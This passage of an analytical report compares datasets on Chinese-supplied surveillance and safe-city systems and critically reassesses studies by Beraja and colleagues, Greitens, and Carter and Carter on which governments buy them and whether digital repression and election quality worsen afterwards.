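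| Huawei's annual report | City | As of 2018 | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions | Huawei's own definition, with no list |

Greitens's rule is stricter than Feldstein's because it excludes cities that merely bought some Hikvision cameras and also excludes platforms from non-Chinese firms. Yet Greitens's count is higher, likely partly because a police data platform can qualify without any AI and partly because Greitens's team searched corporate, government and media reports in four languages. Since the narrower definition produced the larger count, at least one of the searches missed many cases.

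Huawei's claim of 700 cities and CSIS's count of 73 agreements could both be correct, because one agreement can cover a whole country or a single neighbourhood. The difference between Huawei's "more than 100" countries and CSIS's 52 is harder to explain. Huawei has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and it declined to give Greitens a list of the countries. Greitens guesses that the true figures are between the company's and the researchers', which seems right, but the range is wide.

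The records also confirm each other less than they appear to. CSIS used Feldstein's index as one of its sources, so a mistaken news report could have entered both. Researchers who want to know whether a country bought a system should look for the contract or loan before counting the purchase's appearance on both lists as two pieces of evidence.

The AidData–RAND finance total of $4.5 billion includes fibre-optic cables, data centres and medical imaging, so most people would not call all of it surveillance. It also covers only low- and middle-income countries that took Chinese state money, which excludes Singapore and Spain, both listed by Huawei as safe-city customers. It stops in 2017, before the Bank of China made its loans for Cameroon's cameras. These choices of scope affect the estimates that Carter and Carter made with AidData's records, and any comparison with the trade database of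 Beraja and co-authors, which includes sellers from outside China. AidData's *China's Global Loans and Grants Dataset, Version 1.0* (2025) extends the parent dataset to 2023 and adds high-income countries.

### Two billion dollars in eleven African countries

The most recent large tally is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. It maps Chinese-supplied systems in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Its authors, who belong to a network of activists, analysts and academics, openly criticise the trade.

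Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. Nigeria spent the most, at over $470 million, followed by Mauritius at $456 million and Kenya at $219 million. Together, these three countries account for more than half of the total. The researchers added up the spending they could find in public sources, but they found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. They conclude that the real total is certainly higher, noting that governments often keep surveillance spending secret.

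That is probably true of commitments, but it is less clear for money that governments have paid. The Mauritian figure almost exactly matches the $455 million that Kasenally reports as the estimated cost over twenty years, and only eight of those years had passed by March 2026. If payments were even, Mauritius would have paid about $180 million by then. The Nigerian figure matches the price of a single project, the National Public Security Communication System, as Onyeagoro (2026) describes it in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*. The two largest entries therefore look like the full prices of two contracts, so "at least $2 billion committed" would be a safer description than "spent".

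In 2023 the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* put Nigeria's known surveillance contracts at $2.7 billion or more over about a decade, nearly six times the institute's 2026 figure. The earlier figure uses a broader definition that includes phone spyware, internet interception, identity databases and social media monitoring, and it covers sellers from the United States, Israel, Australia, the European Union and Britain as well as China. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show a fall in spending.

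The 2026 study found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. This does not show that they had no effect, which would require a comparison with similar districts that have no cameras. Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on Chinese platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent", and the IDS researchers evidently found little to change that.

Huawei claimed in its marketing that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the Kenyan areas its system covered. CSIS checked this against Kenyan police statistics, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was above its level before installation. These figures seriously undermine Huawei's claim, but they don't show that the cameras failed, because Nairobi was changing in other ways and people may report more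 crimes when they expect the police to respond.

The findings on law are firmer because anyone can check whether a statute exists. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that almost none of the eleven countries has legislation specifically for public cameras, facial recognition or AI. The study also found no independent oversight bodies and weak means of redress for people the systems harm. A general privacy law can fill part of that gap, but in Mauritius, which has a good one, the prime minister can exempt the cameras from it.

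### What the records miss

The most obvious gap in the record is secret purchases, but even public ones are easy to miss. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine African countries that use Chinese-backed smart-city surveillance. It omits Nigeria, which the IDS study ranks as the largest buyer of the eleven it examined, and Cameroon, whose government announced its purchase on a front page. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen African governments that use surveillance technology from one supplier, Huawei. A researcher who compared buyers with non-buyers using the shorter list would misclassify several buyers, which would usually make any effect of the technology look smaller than it is.

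Other errors inflate the counts. CSIS counts memorandums of understanding, which don't commit anyone to build anything. Cameroon's second phase still had no lender years after the government planned it. Greitens's count is cumulative, so a country that bought a platform in 2010 and let it fall apart would still be counted in 2019. All the country-level records also treat a system in one Manila business district the same as a network across several cities, because each counts as one country with surveillance.

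Even a complete list of contracts would not show what each system includes. A "safe city" project can mean facial recognition linked to the national identity register, or just ordinary cameras and a better emergency line. Several companies often supply different layers of the same system, and Greitens notes that some cities mix Chinese and Western technology.

Records that cover only Chinese sellers can miss countries that bought their systems elsewhere. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries in the IDS study, but the study set out to map Chinese surveillance, so this is weak evidence about Africa's other 44 countries. The researchers also noted suppliers from South Korea, Israel and the United States, and judged that Chinese firms provide and finance the vast majority of smart-city systems on the continent. That may well be correct for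 cameras, but the same shouldn't be assumed for spyware and interception.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between types of government. We know about the missing vouchers in Mauritius because its auditors reported the problem publicly and its legislators had been asking questions. A dictatorship could buy the same system from the same company and leave no record except, perhaps, an entry in a Chinese bank's accounts. Suppliers' advertising and rulers' boasting reveal some of these purchases, but the records probably still undercount those by the most closed governments, which makes democracies look like keener customers than they are.

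## Which governments buy, and what happens to their institutions

Rich democracies are more likely than dictatorships to use AI surveillance. Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment recorded it in 51 percent of advanced democracies, 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the regimes in between, according to the figures quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021). Wealth probably explains much of the difference, since cameras and software are expensive. To find out whether a country's political system affects what it buys, researchers have to compare countries of similar wealth and separate demand for surveillance from demand for technology in general.

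*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, is the most ambitious study of these questions. The April 2025 version finds that China's sales of surveillance AI lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, that these countries buy more of it in years of unrest, and that elections got worse in the countries where unrest raised purchases most. Greitens, a political scientist using different records, finds that regime type has little effect on which countries buy, while crime and closeness to China matter more.

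### Finding 1,636 deals

Beraja and colleagues started from the bibliography of Feldstein's index, which has 1,300 citations on 75 countries. They used a program to download each source and extract the exporting country, the importing country, the company, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. Research assistants then checked the results. Only 313 of the 1,300 citations described a deal. The others could still be valid evidence for Feldstein's index, which recorded whether a government uses AI surveillance, because a report on a home-built system can show that. But the number of citations is a poor guide to how many sales took place.

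The team then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report, which added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. A further search, covering 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database, brought the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215. China had the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

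To see how many deals the program missed, the team reread all 206 sources about Google that the program had rejected and found two deals. This suggests that the sorting was reliable, but Google is an easy case because it is an American company that publishes in English. The check also can't detect sales that nobody announced.

The dataset doesn't show how large most deals were either. The team could find a price for only about 5 percent of them, so equipment for one building counts the same as a national network.

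The paper also defines "surveillance AI" broadly. Its examples include a Huawei safe-city system in Laos, Bosch security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli "digital intelligence" product that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers. The paper counts sales to private companies on the grounds that many of them are government subcontracts. Because the category is broad, it repeats many of its tests on smart-city deals alone.

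### Surveillance compared with other technology

A country might buy surveillance AI from China because it buys many kinds of goods from China. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues compare these deals with trade in other "frontier technologies", using 16 customs categories that they associate with fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. The categories match these fields only loosely (one covers steam turbines), but they give a baseline for how much advanced equipment a country normally imports.

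For China's exports, the comparison takes this form:

*trade* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *regime* + *b*₂ × *AI* + *b*₃ × (*regime* × *AI*) + controls + error

Each observation pairs one product with one country that could buy it. *Trade* is 1 if China sells the product to that country and 0 otherwise. *Regime* is 1 for an autocracy or weak democracy, which in the paper's tables means a Polity score below 7, and 0 for a mature democracy. *AI* is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 otherwise. The controls include the country's GDP and its distance from China.

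The key number, *b*₃, is the gap between mature democracies and other countries in buying surveillance AI, minus the same gap for other products. Suppose China sells surveillance AI to 40 percent of mature democracies and 62 percent of other countries, but sells other advanced goods to 98 percent of both groups. The gap is 22 percentage points for surveillance AI and zero for the other goods, so *b*₃ is 0.22.

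That is close to the actual estimate for China, which is 0.222 with a standard error of 0.103. The standard error measures an estimate's imprecision. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell apart from zero, and this one is slightly larger than that.

| Exporter and period | Extra lean towards autocracies and weak democracies | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
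| China, all years | 22 points | 10 | 2 to 42 |
| China, before 2018 | 17 points | 10 | −3 to 36 |
| United States, all years | −2 points | 8 | −17 to 14 |
| United States, before 2018 | −23 points | 10 | −43 to −3 |

China's sales lean towards less democratic countries, while American sales show no clear lean. The size of the Chinese lean is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with both a minor difference of 5 points and a very serious one of 40.

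The earlier period matters because American companies may have withdrawn from some markets voluntarily. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) adopted policies against some or all sales of this kind to governments or police, the first of them in 2018. The difference between the two exporters already existed before then, and American sales leaned more strongly towards mature democracies in those years, which suggests that the policies did not create it. The appendix's Chinese estimates for the earlier period should be treated with caution, because they are identical in every cell to those in another table that uses only deals from Feldstein's bibliography. They may have been copied from one table to the other by mistake.

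### What the regime result does and does not say

The abstract states that autocracies and weak democracies "are more likely to import surveillance AI". Across all exporters, this is true only relative to other frontier technology. In the main specification, these countries are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other frontier technology from a given exporter. The gap is 3.3 points smaller for surveillance AI, which leaves them about half a point less likely to buy it. They import little advanced technology for their size and location, but surveillance AI is an exception.

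The raw averages show the same pattern. Over the whole period, the mature democracies among the world's 100 largest economies averaged 18.2 deals each, and the other countries averaged 8.5. From China alone, mature democracies averaged 1.6 deals and the others 2.2. China's share of purchases was therefore about 9 percent in the first group and 26 percent in the second. The China figures should trouble a reader worried about dictators acquiring cameras more than the totals do, but they concern the choice of supplier, and a government that could not buy from China might buy elsewhere.

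The size of China's overall lead as a seller also depends on which countries it is compared with. The paper estimates that China is 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a given country, relative to other frontier goods. But most of those other exporters sold no surveillance AI at all. Compared with the United States alone, China's advantage is 17 points.

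Beraja and colleagues also compared regime type with 167 other features of the importing country, replacing it with each one in turn and re-estimating the model. Regime type ranked among the strongest, at 0.222, but above-median energy production (0.290) and the size of the labour force (0.237) were higher. Population (0.215) and riots (0.214) were almost level with it. These figures support "China sells surveillance AI to big countries" about as well as "China sells surveillance AI to undemocratic ones". Because the features were entered one at a time, the exercise can't show which associations would hold if the features were included in the same model. The list also lacks crime rates and any measure of partnership with China, the two factors Greitens emphasises.

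The paper tests a rival explanation, Chinese money. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI (0.004, standard error 0.049), and adding aid to the model barely changed the result for regime type. A narrower measure of Chinese financing shows a larger association (0.036, standard error 0.021). This is weak evidence of a link, but state loans pay for safe-city systems so often that it would be surprising if there were no link.

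### Buying in years of unrest

If governments want surveillance AI for repression, they should want it most when people are protesting. The same four economists had found a similar pattern among local governments inside China in a paper called "AI-tocracy". To look for it abroad, Beraja and colleagues compare each autocracy and weak democracy with itself over time, testing whether it was more likely to buy from China in its more turbulent years. This rules out permanent differences between countries and worldwide trends, such as the industry's growth, as explanations.

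Governments appear more likely to sign Chinese deals in years of greater unrest, but the evidence is tentative. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal in the same year rose by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 4.1). Allowing each country its own time trend raises the estimate to 9.4 points (4.7). These effects are large given that countries averaged only 2.2 deals over 14 years, or about one every six years. But the first estimate misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second barely reaches it. Mature democracies show no such rise.

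Beraja and colleagues suggest that unrest causes the purchases, because imports were not already different two years before the unrest. That test is rather thin, since it compares one earlier year with another. The timing is also puzzling, because safe-city deals can take years to arrange. In Mauritius, about three years passed between Huawei's bid and the loan. Unrest is unlikely to start a deal that a government signs the same year, but it could well prompt the government to sign one already under discussion. Cameroon fits this explanation, since it already had some Huawei cameras when it signed the larger contract during the Anglophone protests.

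Some of the pattern could also come from how unrest and deals are measured. The unrest figures cover 18.4 million events from GDELT, a database that software compiles from the world's news. These events include protests and violence, but also demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval. A country that gets more press attention in some year may therefore show both more "unrest" and more reported deals. The paper finds no rise with unrest for other frontier goods, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because those figures come from customs records and don't depend on press attention. The lack of a rise in mature democracies is evidence against it.

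The evidence that governments under pressure turn to China in particular is also weaker than the paper suggests. For American surveillance AI, the estimates are 0.110 without country trends (standard error 0.152) and 0.236 with them (standard error 0.142). The paper describes this as no differential rise, but both estimates are higher than the Chinese ones and much noisier. The two sets of results may use different units, so their sizes are hard to compare, but the American estimates do not show that unrest leaves American sales unaffected.

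Imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment and construction did not. This looks more like governments seeking means of coercion than a general rise in Chinese interest in troubled countries.

### What happened to elections

Beraja and colleagues use NELDA, a dataset on how governments conduct national elections, to test whether institutions declined. They combine 27 of its questions into an index and check whether it fell further between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s in countries that made more Chinese deals during years of high unrest. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in these deals was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index (standard error 0.209). This is a big decline, since the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across countries of this kind.

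| Buyers and purchases | Outcome | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from China | Overall index | −0.556 | 0.209 |
| Same, smart-city deals only | Overall index | −0.206 | 0.240 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from the United States | Overall index | −0.671 | 0.360 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from China | Fair elections | 0.091 | 0.340 |
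| Same | No media bias | −0.357 | 0.213 |
| Same | Peaceful elections | −0.774 | 0.197 |
| Same | Election monitoring | −0.473 | 0.107 |

The index's decline came mainly from violence, protest and problems with monitors, while its fair-elections component did not fall. That component measures whether the opposition could run, whether the government harassed it and whether voters had a choice. The problems behind the decline are bad signs, but they are not what we would expect to see first if cameras were helping rulers shut down their opponents.

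Some of the questions are also awkward measures of accountability. A country's score drops if people protest after an election, or if critical reports about the government's handling of the election reach large numbers of people, which is what a working press is supposed to achieve. A country with an angrier public and braver journalists could thus score worse. The paper also counts only deals made during high unrest, so its result may partly reflect that countries with more unrest have more turbulent elections. The result remains after controlling for total unrest, which is reassuring, but one total for the whole period only crudely captures when the unrest happened.

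The result for smart-city deals weakens the case for blaming cameras. These deals are the closest to the safe-city systems that critics worry about, but the estimate for them is less than half as large and could easily be due to chance. The paper describes it as similar but smaller.

A second test, which follows countries year by year, is more favourable to the paper. Imports in years of high unrest preceded lower scores over the next few years. The same was true for smart-city deals and for the fair-elections part of the index. The effect was much smaller, though. In years of average unrest, imports preceded no decline (0.028, standard error 0.019). If the equipment itself damaged elections, some damage should probably appear in those years too.

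Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were also associated with a fall of 0.671, slightly larger than the fall for Chinese purchases, although with a standard error of 0.360 the result could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that Chinese equipment is uniquely harmful. Governments that are already increasing their control may buy surveillance equipment from any country willing to sell it.

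Beraja and colleagues more or less accept this reading, writing that imports and institutional erosion "may be joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". They do not claim to have ruled out a selection effect, so people who cite the paper as proof that Chinese AI destroys democracy are claiming more than it does.

### One in 21 against five in 23

Beraja and colleagues divide autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they imported during years of high unrest. One of the 21 heavier importers (5 percent) became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers (22 percent).

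The paper warns that the sample is small but reports no test of the difference. Fisher's exact test, calculated for this report, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, regardless of their imports, a split at least this unlikely would occur about one time in five.

The result is also very fragile, because it depends on how a single country is classified. If one of the five lighter importers that democratised had been a heavy importer, the split would have been two against four and the p-value about 0.67. If the one heavy importer that democratised had been a lighter one, the split would have been none against six and the p-value about 0.02, which is statistically significant.

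Another problem is that the groups reflect total imports, apparently regardless of whether a country bought before or after its transition. A country that democratised in 2010, when few such deals existed, would probably be among the lighter importers, but its example would not show whether surveillance prevents democratisation. Democratisation is also a narrow test of entrenchment. A ruler can lose power to a rival, a party or a general without the country becoming a democracy, and the count omits these exits.

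None of this shows that surveillance fails to entrench regimes. With six transitions in total, the data could have detected only an enormous effect.

### Partnership with China, and crime

*Exporting Authoritarian Social Control*, a working paper by Greitens and Edward Goldring, finds that the strongest predictor of which countries have received Chinese surveillance technology is whether a country has a strategic partnership with China and at what level. Greitens (2025) reports this finding in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony to a US congressional commission. These partnerships are formal, graded diplomatic labels. Iran, for example, has had a "comprehensive strategic partnership" since 2016.

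The testimony reports this result in one sentence, without a coefficient or a list of the other factors tested. "Strongest predictor" could therefore mean that regime type has no effect after controlling for partnership, or that its effect is slightly smaller than partnership's.

There are good reasons to expect partnership with China to affect which governments buy. China has citizens, companies and loans in partner countries, and capable local police help to protect them. Zhuang and colleagues found that 31 of the Chinese police ministry's 170 bilateral agreements deal with protecting Chinese interests abroad. Officials who already meet about drug trafficking are also well placed to discuss buying a command centre.

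China's police partners also include countries that are not autocracies. The five countries that signed their first bilateral police agreement with China after April 2022 were Burundi, Greece, Hungary, Mexico and Rwanda, which have little in common politically.

Greitens describes two kinds of customer for Chinese security assistance. Some governments want help to stay in power. When Xi visited Vietnam in December 2023, the two countries explicitly agreed to cooperate on regime security, including against "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments. Other governments have a real problem with violent crime and find that China can supply something relevant quickly and at a reasonable price. The same equipment suits both, so a record of the sale doesn't show which kind of customer a government is.

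Earlier work on the dataset of police platforms is consistent with this. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, while the level of democracy was not strongly related to adoption. Buyers ranged from France and Germany to Laos and Saudi Arabia.

A government that wants cameras to watch its opponents has reason to say they are for fighting crime, so officials' statements prove little about why it buys them. The correlation between crime rates and purchases is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what officials say. But it describes countries on average, and the president of a violent country can want cameras for both purposes.

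### How both sides can be right

Part of the disagreement is about wording. In the round numbers used earlier, China sells surveillance AI to 40 percent of mature democracies and 62 percent of other countries. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between regime type and buying is only about 0.22. An economist can call this a 22-point political bias, while a political scientist can call the same result relatively little correlation.

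The rest comes from what each study counts and what it holds constant.

| Study | What counts as a purchase | How it treats regime type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein's Carnegie index | Any AI surveillance in use, from any seller | Share of each regime type, with no adjustment for wealth | Advanced democracies use it most |
| Beraja and colleagues | An announced deal, including sales to companies | Polity score below 7 or not, adjusted for GDP and distance and compared with other goods | China's sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies |
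| Greitens (2020) | A Chinese police data platform with a command centre | Level of democracy | Weak relationship, while crime and strategic importance matter |
| Greitens and Goldring | Chinese surveillance technology | Compared with partnership as a predictor | Partnership is the strongest predictor |

Democracies are richer on average, and rich countries buy more of most things, so a simple comparison will understate how much autocracies buy for their income. Beraja and colleagues correct for this by adjusting for GDP. The unadjusted figures are more useful for finding where most of the equipment is, and the adjusted figures are more useful for judging whether autocrats are especially inclined to buy it.

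The datasets also cover different products. A company that installs face recognition in its offices counts as a buyer in the first dataset but not the second, while a police platform that uses no AI would count only in the second.

Partnership is the hardest case because it can make a regime effect appear or disappear. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, 50 are China's partners and 50 are not. Of the partners, 35 are autocracies or weak democracies and 15 are mature democracies. Among the non-partners, the numbers are reversed. China sells to 80 percent of its partners and 20 percent of the others, regardless of how they are governed. It therefore sells to 31 of the 50 autocracies and weak democracies and 19 of the 50 mature democracies. That gap of 24 points is about what Beraja and colleagues estimate, even though China has no political preference in this example. The gap falls to zero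 when a researcher compares partners only with partners.

Regime type could still matter in such a world. Perhaps those 35 governments became partners because they are autocracies that fear an uprising and wanted help preventing one. In that case, regime type leads to purchases through partnership, and adjusting for partnership hides that effect. Purchases may also lead to partnerships, since Greitens argues that China uses security assistance to build them. North Korea, Iran and Russia were among the earliest buyers of Chinese surveillance technology, but all three are autocracies close to Beijing, so we can't use them to choose between the explanations. The informative cases are democracies with a high-level partnership and autocracies without one.

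According to Carter and Carter, autocracies account for 81 percent of Huawei's transfers to Africa. This figure alone doesn't show that Huawei prefers autocracies, because a seller with no preference would have a similar share if autocracies made up about 80 percent of the continent's potential customers. Testing for a preference requires comparing the figure with the share of African countries that were autocracies, and ideally accounting for the countries' size and wealth too.

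### Buying and decline

The dispute over who buys matters because the selection effect could explain much of any later decline in institutions if the typical customer is an autocrat under pressure, but much less if it is the mayor of a city with a high murder rate.

Some researchers doubt that there is a general decline. Gagliardone (2020) studied Chinese support for communications in Africa and concluded that more Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism, though weak regulation made safe-city projects a concern. *Can Big Brother Travel?*, a 2025 University of Chicago thesis, uses the same news database as Beraja and colleagues and argues that existing scholarship substantially overstates China's export of digital repression. These conclusions conflict with the trade study less than they seem to, because Gagliardone considers communications financing in general and the trade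 study itself finds no decline after purchases in years of ordinary unrest.

In *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, Greitens described a project to measure the technology's effects on public safety, human rights, democratic backsliding and alignment with China, and wrote that nobody yet knew whether the technology would weaken democracy. The 2025 testimony goes further, stating that Chinese tools have contributed to stronger political control in North Korea, Iran and Russia. Its North Korean example is a mobile phone network that Huawei helped to build in 2008 and that can monitor nearly everything its users do. This is plausible for one very closed country, but the network has nothing to do with AI cameras, and North Korea already had little accountability to lose.

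A fairly simple study could settle part of the dispute over buyers. It would add each country's level of partnership with China and its murder rate, both measured before the purchase, to the data on the 1,636 deals and measure how much of the 22-point lean remains. If most of it remained, regime type would matter in its own right. If it disappeared, researchers would next need to find out why autocracies become China's partners.

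## Whether imports increase digital repression

Carter and Carter provide the main statistical evidence that imported equipment changes how governments behave. They estimate that after receiving Huawei technology, autocracies blocked more websites, shut down the internet more often, monitored social media more closely and became more likely to arrest people for online posts. They report no consistent effect in democracies. The evidence is strongest for shutdowns in autocracies and weakest for social media monitoring, where the effect may be just as large in democracies.

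Carter and Carter's results on who buys are closer to Greitens's than to the trade study's. Huawei's transfers went mainly to populous and poorer countries that also received Chinese aid, and regime type made no difference after controlling for these factors. Democracies received about 55 percent of the total value, but only because Indonesia received $391 million. Excluding Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70 percent.

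This makes the selection effect a little less worrying, but an average across all autocracies does not show whether the ones that bought the technology were already about to crack down.

### Estimating what would have happened

The simplest way to estimate the effect of imports is to compare the change in digital repression in countries that bought AI surveillance with the change in countries that did not. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the imports. That is unlikely, because many governments began controlling the internet as more people got online, and some responded much more strongly than others.

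Xu (2017), in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, developed a way to allow for these different responses. In Carter and Carter's version, the model is:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *β*ᵢₜ × *Treated*ᵢₜ + *δX*ᵢₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ is the level of repression in country *i* in year *t*. *Treated* is 0 before the year of a large enough Huawei transfer and 1 from that year onwards, and *β* is the effect of the transfer. *X* contains measurable factors, such as protests, coups, elections and GDP. *f*ₜ is a trend that affects every country, such as the spread of social media, and *λ*ᵢ is how strongly country *i* responds to it. Nobody observes either directly, so the method estimates both from the data. *ε* contains everything else.

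The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the common trends, using countries that never bought.
2. Find how strongly each buyer responded to those trends before its purchase.
3. Predict the buyer's repression after the purchase from the trends and its usual response.
4. Subtract the prediction from what actually happened, and average the result over all buyers and years.

Here is a made-up example with one trend, two non-buyers and a buyer that makes its purchase just before year 4:

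| Repression score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buyer A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Non-buyer B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Buyer, actual | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Buyer, predicted without the purchase | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The buyer's score had always been twice country A's, so we would have expected it to reach 2.0 in year 4 without the purchase. It exceeded that by 0.3, which is the estimated effect. Simply comparing the buyer's rise of 1.1 between years 3 and 4 with the non-buyers' average rise of 0.3 would have put the effect at 0.8.

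The example also illustrates a danger that Xu points out. The buyer responds to the trend more strongly than either non-buyer, so the data don't show how a country like it would behave without a purchase, and the method has to extrapolate to make a prediction. Estimates can also be biased when there are few years of data before the purchase.

Xu's method removes the influence of shared trends but not of a shock that hits one country alone. If the ruler in the example decided in year 4 to crack down and bought the equipment as part of that plan, as may have happened in Cameroon, the method would count the whole 0.3 as an effect of the equipment.

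Carter and Carter use matrix completion, a method closely related to Xu's. Like Xu's, it uses data from the buyers' own years before the purchase and cannot account for shocks to a single country.

### What rose in autocracies

Carter and Carter count a country as a buyer once it receives a Huawei transfer above a certain value, and they repeat the analysis with thresholds of $250,000, $500,000, $1 million, $5 million and $10 million. Forty countries passed the lowest threshold and 19 passed the highest. The main analysis requires at least five years of data before the transfer, so it drops some of the earliest buyers.

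The four outcomes come from V-Dem's surveys of country experts:

- **Internet filtering:** how often the government blocks political websites.
- **Internet shutdowns:** how often it cuts off domestic access to the internet.
- **Social media monitoring:** how thoroughly it watches political content.
- **Arrests for online content:** how likely it is to arrest someone who posts political content against it.

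A score on these scales means little by itself, so Carter and Carter compare the effects with the average gap between autocracies and democracies. The shares below use the gaps in 2000 reported in their *Online Appendix* (2024), from before Huawei's transfers began. The estimates are for transfers of at least $250,000, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Share of gap | Effect in democracies | Share of gap |
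|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.279 (0.088) | 13% | 0.140 (0.059) | 7% |
| Shutdowns | 0.317 (0.083) | 19% | −0.117 (0.108) | −7% |
| Monitoring | 0.275 (0.122) | 14% | 0.205 (0.110) | 11% |
| Arrests | 0.194 (0.062) | 8% | −0.093 (0.152) | −4% |

All four estimates for autocracies are more than twice their standard errors. The effect on filtering is about an eighth of the gap between the typical score of a Western democracy, such as Canada or France, and Uganda's 2021 score. That is meaningful, but most of the difference between a free internet and a repressive one has other causes.

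The article gives larger shares, of 20 to 25 percent for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring and about 10 percent for arrests. These fit the $1 million threshold, where the same calculation gives 19, 26, 21 and 9 percent, but not the $250,000 threshold.

Two patterns support the idea that the equipment caused the increase. Larger transfers generally had larger effects. The estimate for filtering rises from 0.279 at the lowest threshold to 0.481 at the highest. Arrests are an exception, with an estimate of 0.131 at $10 million that could easily be due to chance. The effects also took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew, as they should if the equipment takes time to install. If a ruler had instead ordered a crackdown along with the equipment, its effects would probably have shown up at once.

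Neither pattern is conclusive. A government planning a bigger crackdown might sign a bigger contract, and some crackdowns build up slowly.

### Are democracies different?

Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei's technology increases digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. They estimate the effect separately for each group and compare which results are statistically significant. This common approach does not test whether the effects differ, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two estimates are nearly the same.

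A direct test divides the difference between two estimates by the standard error of that difference. The result, called *z*, should be beyond about 2 in either direction before we treat the difference as more than chance. Carter and Carter do not report such a test, so the figures here are this report's own calculation. They treat the two samples as independent. For filtering at the $250,000 threshold:

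*z* = (0.279 − 0.140) / √(0.088² + 0.059²) = 0.139 / 0.106 ≈ 1.3

| Outcome | *z* at $250,000 | *z* at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Shutdowns | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Monitoring | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Arrests | 1.7 | 2.0 |

At the lower threshold, only shutdowns clearly differ between autocracies and democracies. At $1 million, filtering clearly differs too, and arrests are borderline. The samples are not perfectly independent, since V-Dem scores both groups and worldwide events affect both. If the two groups' errors tend to move together, the true values of *z* are somewhat higher.

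Monitoring does not differ at either threshold. The article describes the effects in democracies as just 3 percent of the gap, but the monitoring estimate of 0.205 is about 11 percent of it. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether Huawei equipment increases monitoring in democracies.

The result for democracies also depends on the cut-off between democracy and autocracy. With the V-Dem cut-off at 0.33 instead of 0.42, a $1 million transfer raises monitoring by 0.394 in democracies (standard error 0.188) and by 0.210 in autocracies (0.069). An alternative classification, based on whether elections are contested and most people can vote, also gives a larger monitoring estimate for democracies than for autocracies. Carter and Carter say that changing the definition leaves their results substantively unchanged. That is fair for autocracies, where filtering and shutdowns rise under every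 definition, but not for monitoring in democracies.

This makes some sense, because a lower cut-off moves countries with poor elections and weak courts into the democratic group, and fewer people watch what those governments do with the equipment.

### How well the results survive other checks

The online appendix repeats the analysis in many ways, and the table shows two of the most informative alternatives for autocracies. The middle column uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes in buyers and non-buyers while allowing the effect to differ by country. The last column keeps the original method but replaces Huawei transfers with above-average amounts of Chinese official finance.

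| Outcome | Main estimate | Staggered differences | Chinese finance instead of Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.279 (0.088) | 0.155 (0.048) | 0.210 (0.148) |
| Shutdowns | 0.317 (0.083) | 0.172 (0.044) | 0.171 (0.118) |
| Monitoring | 0.275 (0.122) | −0.014 (0.044) | 0.309 (0.132) |
| Arrests | 0.194 (0.062) | 0.129 (0.046) | 0.186 (0.077) |

With the alternative estimator, the effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests shrink but remain significant, while the effect on monitoring disappears. A simpler regression on the amount of money each country received shows a clear effect only on shutdowns. Shutdowns are therefore the only outcome that rises in autocracies under every estimator Carter and Carter use.

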